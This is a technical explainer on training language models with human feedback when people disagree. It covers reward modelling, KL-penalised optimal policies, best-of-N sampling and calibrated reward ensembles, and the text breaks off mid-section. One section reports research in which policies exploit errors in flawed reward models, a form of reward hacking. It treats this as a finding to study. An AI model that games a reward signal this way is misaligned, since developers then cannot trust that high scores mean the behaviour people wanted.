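# From a distribution over reward functions to a distribution over model behaviour

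## Reward functions, policies and people who disagree

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y | x) to every possible response y. This mapping from prompts to probabilities is the model's *policy*. Developers shape the policy in several rounds of training. One of them, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses people's judgements about which of two responses is better. The standard method fits a *reward function* r(x, y) to those judgements, which scores how desirable each response is, and then trains the policy to favour high-scoring responses.

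A single reward function suits questions on which people broadly agree. People often disagree about politics, religion or taste, and fitting one function anyway produces what Shapira, Xiong and Singh call a "majoritarian compromise" in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) instead propose fitting several reward functions, weighting them to match how people divide, and training a separate policy on each. Model behaviour then varies with people's judgements, though how closely it follows them depends on the details of training.

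### From comparisons to a trained policy

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out the pipeline in its now familiar form in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Working at OpenAI with about 40 contractors, they turned the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

The team first trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that contractors had written to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting model, before any training on preferences, is the *reference policy*, π₀.

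Next came comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt, and the team fitted a reward model to the pairs. A reward model is a language model whose output layer gives a single score instead of a next word. Fitting one requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) treats it as the two-response case of a more general model for rankings. For responses A and B it sets

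P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, A has an even chance of being picked. A lead of 1 raises that chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95 per cent. The lead is the logarithm of the odds that a person picks A. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves them unchanged. To fit the scores, the team minimised the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the recorded pairs. This average is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices people made.

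Last, the team trained the policy against the reward model. In the general form that Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives in his textbook, training looks for the policy π that maximises

(average of r(x, y) over responses y drawn from π) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the *KL penalty*. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

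KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y | x) · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ], summed over all responses y.

The divergence is zero when the two policies coincide. Suppose the reference policy produces A and B half the time each. A policy that produces them 60 to 40 has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that always produces A has a divergence of about 0.69. The number β sets the penalty for each unit of divergence. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point, as Lambert explains, while a small β lets the optimiser move it further to increase reward.

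Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty on the policy's movement because the reward model is only an estimate of what people want, and they wanted to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (2023) gives the related reason that the penalty keeps the policy's responses from drifting far from the kind of text on which the reward model learned to score.

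Lambert describes RLHF as one of several methods now used to train a model after its initial training. The others include imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on tasks, such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Disagreement between people matters most in RLHF, because the only standard there is what people say they prefer.

### What a majority label discards

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses the question of whether the city should expand car-free streets as an illustration. Suppose response A argues for expansion and response B for keeping current access, and 60 of 100 annotators prefer A while the other 40 prefer B. A *soft label* records the fraction who prefer A, 0.6, while a majority label records only that most annotators preferred A.

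The two labels train the reward model towards different scores. Let d be A's lead over B in score. With the soft label, the loss is −0.6 · log σ(d) − 0.4 · log σ(−d), which is lowest where σ(d) = 0.6, at d = log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With the majority label, the loss is −log σ(d), which keeps falling as d grows, from 0.51 at d = 0.41 to 0.05 at d = 3, so no finite lead minimises it. In practice, the other comparisons in the data and the end of training limit the lead, but the majority label contains no information about how large it should be. A vote of 95 to 5 produces the same majority label as a vote of 60 to 40, although with soft labels its loss would be lowest at a lead of about 2.94.

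The information is lost when someone counts the votes and keeps only the winner, not when the Bradley–Terry model is fitted. If the developer enters all 100 votes as separate comparisons, the fitted lead is again 0.41. Halpern and colleagues report that alignment datasets typically keep only the winner. They call this surprising, since under Bradley–Terry the fraction of votes each response gets shows how small the gap between the two is.

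Close votes are common enough for this to matter. In the four datasets that Halpern and colleagues used, the average share of annotators in the majority ranged from 63 per cent, in a collection of general instructions called MultiPref, to 84 per cent, in a set of summaries of Reddit posts. (One of the four, PersonalLLM, uses reward models instead of human annotators.) These shares show that annotators disagree, but they are a poor guide to how a whole population would split, because three of the four datasets average fewer than eight votes per pair. If four annotators chose at random, the average majority share would be about 69 per cent, which is higher than MultiPref's.

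InstructGPT's contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. If every comparison were equally contested, they would have split roughly 84 to 16 on each one. A single reward function handled this much disagreement fairly well. When Ouyang and colleagues divided the contractors into five groups and trained a reward model on four, it predicted the fifth group's choices with 69.6 per cent accuracy, against 72.4 per cent for the groups it was trained on. But all the contractors belonged to one small hired team, and Ouyang and colleagues say the procedure aligned the model to "a specific group of people", mostly the labellers and researchers. They left open how well it would work on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

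Soft labels don't distinguish noise from disagreement either. A lead of 0.41 could mean that everybody finds A slightly better and their votes are noisy, or that 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. Halpern and colleagues point out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes the first, treating annotators as interchangeable and each vote as a noisy observation of one underlying reward. In both cases the fitted function scores A above B, and a policy trained hard on it may produce A far more than 60 per cent of the time, an effect known as preference collapse.

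### Several rewards in place of one

A *reward ensemble* is a finite set of reward functions r₁, …, rₖ with weights α₁, …, αₖ, none of them negative, that sum to one. For the streets question two members are enough. Let r₁ score A above B and carry a weight of 0.6, and let r₂ score B above A and carry 0.4. The weight behind A now equals the share of people who prefer it, and an ensemble for which this holds on every pair of responses is *pairwise calibrated*. A member need not correspond to any real person or group. (Researchers also build ensembles of reward models to express uncertainty about a single correct reward, which is a separate use of the same device.)

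Training on each member separately, from the same reference policy and with the same kind of KL penalty, produces k *per-reward policies* π₁, …, πₖ. The developer can keep these as a set without specifying which one answers a given user. The developer can also combine them into a *policy mixture*, which draws policy πⱼ with probability αⱼ for each request and so produces response y with probability Σⱼ αⱼ πⱼ(y | x). Alternatively, the developer can skip the separate policies and train one *averaged-reward policy* on the weighted mean of the rewards, Σⱼ αⱼ rⱼ(x, y).

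A mixture of policies, each trained on one reward function from an ensemble, can behave very differently from a single policy trained on the ensemble's average reward. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B. The reward function r₁ represents the first group and gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, while r₂ represents the second group and does the reverse. If the reference policy is equally likely to produce either and β is very small, the policy for r₁ almost always produces A and the policy for r₂ almost always produces B, so a mixture weighted by group size produces A about 60 per cent of the time. The averaged reward is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, so a single policy trained on it produces A nearly every time, and the 40 people who prefer B almost never get it.

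Whether a set of policies, a mixture or an averaged-reward policy reflects a divided population depends on what "reflect" means. In one sense, the mixture does and the averaged-reward policy doesn't. But a resident who asks the mixture once about car-free streets gets a single view, chosen at random, with no sign that others exist.

### Three senses of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three things a pluralistic model might do.

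The first is to show the range of reasonable answers. They call this *Overton pluralism*, after the political science term for the range of ideas the public finds acceptable. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic model presents all such answers, possibly combined in one text. On car-free streets, it would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for no change. This suits requests for advice. The difficulty is that somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a careless decision makes weak positions look as well supported as strong ones. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give this kind of answer.

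*Steerable pluralism* is a model's ability to answer a prompt x in a way that faithfully reflects a chosen attribute a, such as a political outlook, a culture or a particular value. Wu and Bodhwani's example is an instruction to put access for people with limited mobility first, and the test is whether the response follows that priority coherently. A response could change with the instruction and still be a stereotype. Developers must also decide which attributes to allow.

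*Distributional pluralism* requires the model to be as likely to give response y to a given prompt as the people it represents. If 50 per cent of residents favour broad expansion, 30 per cent exemptions and 20 per cent no change, the model's answers over many requests should roughly match those proportions. Sorensen and colleagues recommend this form of pluralism for simulating populations and trying out surveys, but they doubt its value where behaviour has to be tightly controlled, as in customer support. Matching a population also reproduces harmful opinions at the rate at which people hold them, unless some limit on what is reasonable excludes them.

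The same paper offered early evidence that alignment training makes this third kind of match worse. It compared pretrained models with their aligned counterparts on multiple-choice survey questions, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The distance from US respondents' answers rose from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, and from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The exception was GPT-3 on a personality questionnaire, where its answers moved closer to people's, though the researchers could not confirm how OpenAI had trained the versions they tested. All these models are now old. The comparison also covers all the tuning between a pretrained model and its aligned version, so it can't show how much of the change is due to the reward.

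A system that satisfies one of these definitions can fail another. A model that lists all three positions on car-free streets every time is Overton pluralistic, but because its answers don't vary, it can't match a population in which most people hold one position. A policy mixture with well-chosen weights might match the population and still show each user only one view. Keeping the per-reward policies as a set leaves more options, and Halpern and colleagues suggest one for each definition: collect an answer from every policy and show the range, pick the policy that fits a user's stated preference, or sample by weight.

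None of the definitions specifies which people count. Wu and Bodhwani argue that a claim of pluralism is incomplete until it names its reference population, because a model can match a population overall and still be wrong about groups within it. In their hypothetical case, two groups of equal size favour an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model gives each group the other's probability. The model's overall rate of 0.5 is correct, but its rate for each group is off by 0.6. A policy mixture that ignores who is asking would give everyone the option half the time, so its rate for each group would be off by 0.3.

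## How one reward function produces one policy

For a given reward function, reference policy and penalty strength β, exactly one policy maximises the training objective, and it has a short formula. The formula shows which features of a reward function affect behaviour. Real training only approximates this policy, more closely for some reward functions than for others.

### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt, leave it out of the notation, and write J(π) for the training objective, the average reward under π minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀). The policy that maximises J is

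π\*(y) = π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ).

Each response's probability under the policy is its reference probability times exp(reward/β), divided by the total of these products over all responses so that the probabilities sum to one. This result predates its use in language models, and *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) traces it to earlier work on reinforcement learning.

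The proof needs only algebra, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show. Taking logarithms of the formula and rearranging gives r(y) = β log[ π\*(y)/π₀(y) ] + β log Z. Putting this in place of r(y) in J cancels the reference policy and leaves

J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and equals zero only when π = π\*. So π\* is the only maximiser, and any other policy scores lower by exactly β times its KL divergence from π\*. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) gives the identity in this form. *EXACT* (2026) derives the same policy with calculus, using a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one.

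Nobody can compute Z for a real language model because there are too many possible responses. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens. The identity is still useful because Z cancels when we compare two policies trained for the same reward and β. The policy with the higher average reward minus penalty is closer to the optimum, so *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) recommends this measure for comparing training methods.

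Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) is the evidence and π\* is the posterior. Under this interpretation, a trained policy can go wrong because the reward defines the wrong target or because training fails to reach the target.

### An example with three responses

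Suppose the model can give three responses to the question about car-free streets: A argues for broad expansion, B for expansion with exemptions, and C for no change. The reference policy produces each a third of the time, and β is 0.1. The ensemble has two reward functions. The first, r₁, has weight 0.6 and scores (A, B, C) as (1, b, 0). The second, r₂, has weight 0.4 and scores them as (0, b, 1). Both give the compromise, B, a score of b, which is between 0 and 1.

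With b = 0.7, the exponentials for r₁ are e¹⁰, e⁷ and e⁰, or about 22,026, 1,097 and 1. Dividing each by their total gives the policy π₁ = (0.953, 0.047, 0.000). With b = 0.3, the middle exponential is e³, about 20, and π₁ = (0.999, 0.001, 0.000). For both values of b, the policy for r₂, π₂, has the same probabilities in reverse order.

So even when r₁ gives the compromise, B, 70 per cent of the top score, its policy produces B less than once in 20 requests. The same is true of π₂, so a mixture of the two policies would also rarely produce B, even though B has the highest average reward at b = 0.7.

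The shortfall identity shows how precise training would have to be to get these probabilities right. With b = 0.7, the optimal policy scores 0.8950 on the objective. A policy that always produces A scores 0.8901, a shortfall of 0.005. One that produces A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent falls short by 0.002, and one that always produces B falls short by 0.305. Favouring the wrong response therefore lowers the score a lot, but the score is nearly the same whether the policy produces B never, 5 per cent of the time or 10 per cent of the time. An optimiser can come very close to the maximum and still leave a large relative error in the probabilities of the responses with the second-highest reward.

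### Which features of a reward matter

Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes Z:

π\*(A) / π\*(B) = [ π₀(A) / π₀(B) ] · exp( [r(A) − r(B)] / β ).

The policy depends only on differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to every response's score for a given prompt leaves it unchanged, even if the constant varies between prompts. Rafailov and colleagues prove this. They also prove that if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability, then for a fixed β each policy corresponds to exactly one reward function, apart from such constants. Two reward functions in an ensemble that differ by more than a constant per prompt therefore have different optimal policies.

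This correspondence is the basis of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the training method that the same paper introduced. DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log[ π(y)/π₀(y) ]. The unknown β log Z is the same for both responses in a comparison and cancels, so a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.

The constants do matter when someone takes the median or minimum of scores from several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that models fitted to comparisons can settle on different constants, which makes either result meaningless. They added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

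Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, because only r/β enters the formula. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the range of the rewards. Under r₁ with b = 0.7, B has a probability of 0.047. Doubling the scores to (2, 1.4, 0) lowers it to 0.002.

Reward changes that keep the responses in the same order can also alter the policy. Lowering b from 0.7 to 0.3 keeps A first, B second and C third, but cuts the probability of B about fiftyfold. Squaring the original scores instead lowers b from 0.7 to 0.49 and the probability of B from 0.047 to 0.006. The pairwise calibration that Halpern and colleagues propose depends only on how each reward orders the responses, so swapping one of these rewards for another doesn't affect it.

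The resulting policy also depends on the reference policy. If the reference policy gives a response zero probability, the resulting policy does too, whatever the reward. When the reference probabilities are unequal, the response with the highest reward may not be the most probable one.

The table gives π₁, as probabilities of A, B and C, for four strengths of the penalty.

| β | b = 0.7 | b = 0.3 |
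|---|---|---|
| 10 | (0.348, 0.338, 0.315) | (0.352, 0.329, 0.319) |
| 1 | (0.474, 0.351, 0.174) | (0.536, 0.266, 0.197) |
| 0.1 | (0.953, 0.047, 0.000) | (0.999, 0.001, 0.000) |
| 0.01 | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) | (1.000, 0.000, 0.000) |

As β grows, the policy approaches the reference policy and the reward has less effect. As β shrinks towards zero, all the probability moves to the response with the highest reward. If several responses tie for the highest reward, they share the probability in proportion to their reference probabilities. Without any penalty, a policy that always gives the highest-reward response is optimal. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse and stress that it would happen even with a perfect reward function and isn't caused by a bad search.

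Developers typically use small values of β, between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). The paper's two-response version of the formula shows how such values affect a policy trained on a single reward fitted to a divided population. If a share p of people prefer A to B, A's fitted lead is log[ p/(1 − p) ], as in the soft-label calculation for car-free streets. With equal reference probabilities, the policy's odds of producing A are then [ p/(1 − p) ] raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, the policy reproduces the split exactly. At β = 0.1, an 80 to 20 split becomes 99.9999 per cent for A. For the 60 to 40 split over car-free streets, the odds at β = 0.1 are 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, so the policy produces A 98 per cent of the time.

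All of this depends on the penalty. Most practical implementations use the divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy, as here, but *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) notes that some researchers have tried other measures of distance. Those measures lead to different optimal policies.

### Why training stops short of the formula

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as an idealised calculation for a finite set of responses, which explains the form of the objective but can't be carried out in practice. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) instead sample responses, score them and adjust the network to make high-scoring ones more probable. These algorithms maximise approximations of J, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* points out. The network may also be unable to represent π\* exactly.

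Developers also commonly stop training after a few passes over the prompts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reported that an explicit KL penalty often changed little compared with stopping once the policy had moved a set distance from its starting point. Where that holds, the length of training determines the policy at least as much as β does, and plugging β into the formula predicts behaviour poorly.

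How far training gets in a fixed time depends partly on *reward variance*, the variance of the reward function's scores over responses drawn from the current policy. This variance is low when the reward function gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, even if it ranks them perfectly. The algorithm then gets almost no signal about how to change the policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. The bound is proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold drop in variance makes it ten times as large.

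Their main experiment used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for human judgement, so that the "true" reward was known. They trained five reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of prompts, from none to all, for which the training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses, which made it perfectly accurate, but squeezed the scores together. On a common scale, its variance was 0.111, against 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five. They then trained the language model Pythia-2.8B on each reward, with three runs per reward.

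The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. The model with the highest variance correctly ranked only 66 per cent of pairs of the policy's own responses. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. A measure that averaged variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. For the first couple of passes, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.256. That advantage disappeared with enough training, as the true reward levelled off sooner under a learned reward and could fall.

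These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team had built to be accurate and slow. The negative correlation for accuracy is therefore not evidence that accuracy is harmful in general, and Razin and colleagues say that the relationship depends on which reward models one compares. Their theory also assumes exact gradients, which no one can compute for a language model. The basic finding about variance still seems solid, since both a proof and an experiment support it. Further runs with a smaller language model and with a different stand-in for the true reward gave similar results.

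Variance also depends on the policy. A reward function that separates one model's likely responses well may give nearly the same score to all of another model's likely responses. When the team trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, the reward model that worked best differed from one language model to another. One of the four, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every starting policy and produced the largest gains in its own score, but the true reward didn't rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate.

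Suppose a developer trains one policy against each reward function in an ensemble, all for the same number of steps. The policies whose reward functions barely separate the reference policy's usual responses will have moved least, so they will look moderate. This is partly because the optimal policy for such a reward function is itself close to the reference. When β is large, the optimal policy's gain in average reward is roughly the variance of the reward under the reference policy, divided by β. The rest of the moderation comes from stopping too early. Without a longer run, it is hard to tell how much each contributes.

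### Best-of-N sampling

A developer can avoid the optimisation problem by using best-of-N sampling instead of training a policy. The reference policy generates N responses to a prompt, the reward function scores them, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. This procedure still defines a policy in the sense used here, because it gives each response a definite probability.

In the three-response example, best-of-N fails to produce A only if A is missing from all N draws, so

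P(A) = 1 − (2/3)ᴺ, P(B) = (2/3)ᴺ − (1/3)ᴺ, P(C) = (1/3)ᴺ.

For N = 8 this gives (0.961, 0.039, 0.000), close to the trained policy for b = 0.7. But best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so b doesn't appear in the calculation. With b = 0.3, best-of-8 still produces B about 4 per cent of the time, whereas the trained policy would produce it about once in 1,100 requests. So a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, as Razin and colleagues note, even if it separates the responses so little that it would be nearly useless for training.

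In best-of-N sampling, N plays roughly the role of 1/β, because a larger N moves the behaviour further from the reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper bound of log N − (N − 1)/N on the KL divergence from that policy. The bound is about 1.2 for N = 8 and 3.2 for N = 64, so it grows slowly while the computation grows in proportion to N. They add that best-of-N tends to do better than reinforcement learning as long as the policy stays close to the reference.

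Best-of-N can select only from responses that the reference policy generates. A response that the reference policy produces once in 100 times has a 47 per cent chance of appearing among 64 candidates. Each reward function in an ensemble can select its highest-scoring response from the same N candidates, so a developer could see roughly how the k per-reward policies would differ before training any of them.

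### Errors in the reward function

Best-of-N sampling and training both favour responses with high scores, including some that score highly only because the reward model has misjudged them. *Helping or Herding?*, from Google, measured how much the results depend on chance differences in how the reward model is made. The team pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models of each size differed only in the random seed, which sets the initial parameters and the sample of pretraining text. For each task, the team then made five reward models from each pretrained model, again changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models per size.

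The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, those of the largest size averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 summaries, they agreed 40 per cent of the time, compared with 57 per cent for two that shared a pretraining seed. Chance agreement would be about 6 per cent. On a dialogue task the figures were 44 and 55 per cent. The reward models' rankings of the policy's responses diverged further during reinforcement learning, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

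In the same experiments, policies that got close to the optimum of a flawed reward sometimes produced worse summaries, as judged by a larger reward model that was more accurate on held-out comparisons. When the smallest reward models provided the training signal, the judge's average score rose from −0.78 at β = 0.3 to −0.40 at β = 0.1, then fell to −1.78 at β = 0.01. With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, it rose throughout, from −0.30 to 1.73. The judge was trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the errors. Scores from a second judge, a general language model that had not seen the data, indicated more exploitation, including with the largest reward models.

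Some errors were common to all the seeds. On the dialogue task, about 8 per cent of the responses in the preference data were lists, but policies trained on three of the five reward models examined produced lists about half the time. Averaging the five models' scores did not prevent this, because the models shared the same error.

These models were small even in 2023, but the disagreement between seeds persisted as size increased from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Later work fits the explanation that reward models become unreliable on text unlike their training data. In 2025, Razin and colleagues tested reward models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that those with high accuracy on a standard dataset but low accuracy on the policy's own responses tended to cause exploitation.

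For each task, the 25 reward models learned from the same human judgements, so their disagreements can't reflect differences of opinion. An ensemble built to represent a divided population will also contain such accidental differences, and training will carry them into the per-reward policies. If two of those policies answer a prompt differently, the cause may be a division among people or a different random seed.

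## Fitting an ensemble of rewards to the way people divide

Halpern and colleagues judge an ensemble by its pairwise calibration, which is how closely the total weight of the members that favour a response matches the share of people who prefer it. In a paper from the main track of NeurIPS 2025, they prove that small ensembles can come close to this standard, give a procedure for training them, and test it on four datasets. The proof that a small ensemble exists is short and convincing. The evidence that the procedure finds a good one is weaker, and the guarantee against extreme members rules out almost nothing when people divide evenly.

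### What pairwise calibration requires

For a prompt x and two responses y₁ and y₂, let p\* be the share of the population that prefers y₁. The ensemble's counterpart, p̂, is the total weight of the reward functions that score y₁ higher:

p̂(x, y₁, y₂) = Σⱼ αⱼ · 1[ rⱼ(x, y₁) > rⱼ(x, y₂) ],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't. The calibration error is the average of (p̂ − p\*)² over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy. An ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if this error is at most ε. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points between the ensemble's share and the population's.

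A lecture by Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, gives a small example in which two of three annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and the third ranks them B, A, C. A single reward function has to put either A or B first. Two reward functions, one for each ranking, with weights of 2/3 and 1/3, reproduce the annotators' split on every pair.

The definition ignores the size of a lead. The paper's appendix considers a version based on the trained policies' probabilities, which is harder to analyse. The definition also assumes that everyone strictly prefers one of any two responses. The team dropped tied votes when it prepared MultiPref, one of its datasets. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question this assumption. A person who judges by several priorities at once may be unable to choose decisively, and even decisive choices may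 not be enough to show how that person wants a system to behave.

The definition doesn't refer to who cast which vote. Earlier methods group annotators by demographic traits or by clustering their past choices, then fit one reward function to each group. Halpern and colleagues reject this approach because it assumes that a group's preferences carry over from one context to another. They cite evidence that traits explain only part of the variation in people's judgements, and that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Narrow groups may also have too little data to train on. These worries are reasonable, but the paper's experiments don't include a clustering method, so they can't show that calibration does better.

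Leaving out identities loses information, because very different populations can produce the same shares. Suppose half of a city's residents rank the three positions on car-free streets as expansion, exemptions, no change, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair then splits 50 to 50. In a second city, half rank them exemptions, expansion, no change, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pair still splits 50 to 50, although exemptions are now the first choice of half the residents and were nobody's first choice in the first city. Pairwise shares alone cannot distinguish the two cities. Halpern and colleagues accept this and look for any ensemble that matches the shares, without claiming to recover the real groups.

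The same ambiguity arises between prompts. If two unrelated questions each split people 60 to 40, we can't tell from the shares whether the two minorities are the same people or mostly different people. A member of a calibrated ensemble may therefore represent a combination of views that few real people hold.

### How many reward functions are enough

If a developer knew the true shares for every pair among m responses to a single prompt, a perfectly calibrated ensemble would need at most m(m − 1)/2 + 1 members, which is 46 for ten responses. Each possible ranking can be written as a list of ones and zeros, with one entry for each of the m(m − 1)/2 pairs, and the population's shares are a weighted average of these lists. By Carathéodory's theorem, any weighted average of points in d dimensions can be written as a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them.

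However, Halpern and colleagues prove that finding this ensemble is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

The difficulty comes from recognising which tables of shares are possible. For example, a population can't have 70 per cent of people preferring A to B, 70 per cent preferring B to C and 70 per cent preferring C to A. Each person's ranking can contain at most two of those three preferences, so the shares can't add up to more than 200 per cent. With more responses there are many more such constraints. An algorithm that quickly found perfect ensembles would also identify impossible tables, because it would fail on them. By a known result in optimisation, a fast test for impossible tables would give a fast solution to the minimum feedback arc set problem, which asks for an ordering of the points in a network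 of arrows that leaves as few arrows as possible pointing backwards. That problem has been known to be NP-hard since 1972.

This hardness concerns exact matches in the worst case. If the developer accepts an error of ε, an ensemble of about 1/(4ε) members is enough, and the proof is the arithmetic of an opinion poll. Draw k people at random, take the reward function that reproduces each person's preferences and give each a weight of 1/k. On a pair where a share p\* prefers y₁, the number of the k who prefer it follows a binomial distribution. The ensemble's share is therefore right on average, with variance

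p\*(1 − p\*)/k ≤ 1/(4k).

The variance is largest when people divide evenly. The bound holds for every pair, so it also holds for the average over all pairs, and the expected calibration error of a random draw is at most 1/(4k). Some draw must have an error no larger than the expected error, so an ensemble with an error of at most 1/(4k) exists.

An error of 0.01, or a typical gap of 10 percentage points, thus takes 25 reward functions. Halving the gap to 5 points takes 100. The paper's experiments use eight, which gives a bound of 0.031, or a typical gap of about 18 points. As with a poll, the required number doesn't depend on the size of the population. It also doesn't depend on the number of prompts or responses.

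The proof assumes that, for each person, some reward function in the available class reproduces their choices on every prompt, so everyone's choices have to be consistent. It also draws the ensemble's members from people's complete reward functions, which nobody observes. It shows that a good small ensemble exists but doesn't provide a way to find one from votes.

### Learning from a handful of votes

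A developer doesn't know p\* and sees only the votes of the few annotators who judged each pair. With n annotators, the observed share p scatters around p\*. Halpern and colleagues show that for any given ensemble, the expected error measured against the votes is the true calibration error plus a constant,

C = average of p\*(1 − p\*)/n.

The constant C is the same for every ensemble, so the ensemble with the lowest expected measured error also has the lowest true error. The size of the measured error is harder to interpret because it includes C. With four annotators and an evenly divided population, C is 0.0625, so a perfect ensemble would seem to miss by 25 percentage points on a typical pair.

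The result holds even for n = 1, where C can be as large as 0.25, so single votes are usable in principle if the developer keeps them as people cast them. It doesn't hold for majority labels, because they don't average out to p\*. Adding annotators makes a majority label a worse estimate of the split. If 60 per cent of the population prefers A, a panel of five will label A the winner about 68 per cent of the time, and a panel of 101 about 98 per cent of the time.

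The paper also bounds how far the measured error can stray from its expected value on a finite dataset. With probability at least 1 − δ over N random comparisons, the gap for every ensemble of k members is at most

√( 2D · log(eN/D) / N ) + √( log(1/δ) / (2N) ), where D = 20(d + 1)k · log( 2(d + 1)k ).

Here d is the VC dimension of the reward functions, the largest number of pairs on which these functions can produce every possible pattern of choices. If the reward is a linear score computed from a fixed numerical summary of the text, d is at most the number of entries in that summary.

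Because D grows slightly faster than k, a smaller ensemble needs less data, which is one of the paper's reasons for keeping ensembles small. But the bound is far too loose to serve as a guarantee for real systems. For eight reward functions and a summary of 4,096 numbers, the size that Meta's Llama-3-8B model uses, D is about 7.3 million. Bringing the first term below 1, the largest possible calibration error, would then take about 39 million comparisons, and the largest dataset in the paper has 263,256. To find out whether an ensemble works on new prompts, a developer has to test it on new prompts, as Halpern and colleagues did.

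### Training each member on what the others miss

Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, because optimising all the weights and all the reward models' parameters at once would take too much computation. Statisticians call this technique forward stagewise additive modelling.

Every member starts from the same language model, already fine-tuned on demonstrations, with a new output layer. For the first member, training minimises the average of

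( p − σ( r₁(x, y₁) − r₁(x, y₂) ) )².

The target is the vote share, so this step needs soft labels. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that training on majority labels instead amounts to the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. The definition of p̂ uses an all-or-nothing comparison, which has no slope for a training algorithm to follow, so the sigmoid σ replaces it.

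For each later member, the procedure computes the residual e = p − p̂, the part of the vote share that the current ensemble misses. It fits σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) to e by training a new reward model, again minimising squared error, then adds the model to the ensemble and refits all the ensemble weights. The earlier reward models stay fixed.

As printed, this objective depends on which response comes first. Swapping the responses changes e to −e but σ(z) to 1 − σ(z), so the two orders train the new model towards different scores. If both orders are equally common in the data, the average target for the first response is e + ½. This makes sense because the new model should favour a response that the current ensemble underrates, and be indifferent where the ensemble is already right.

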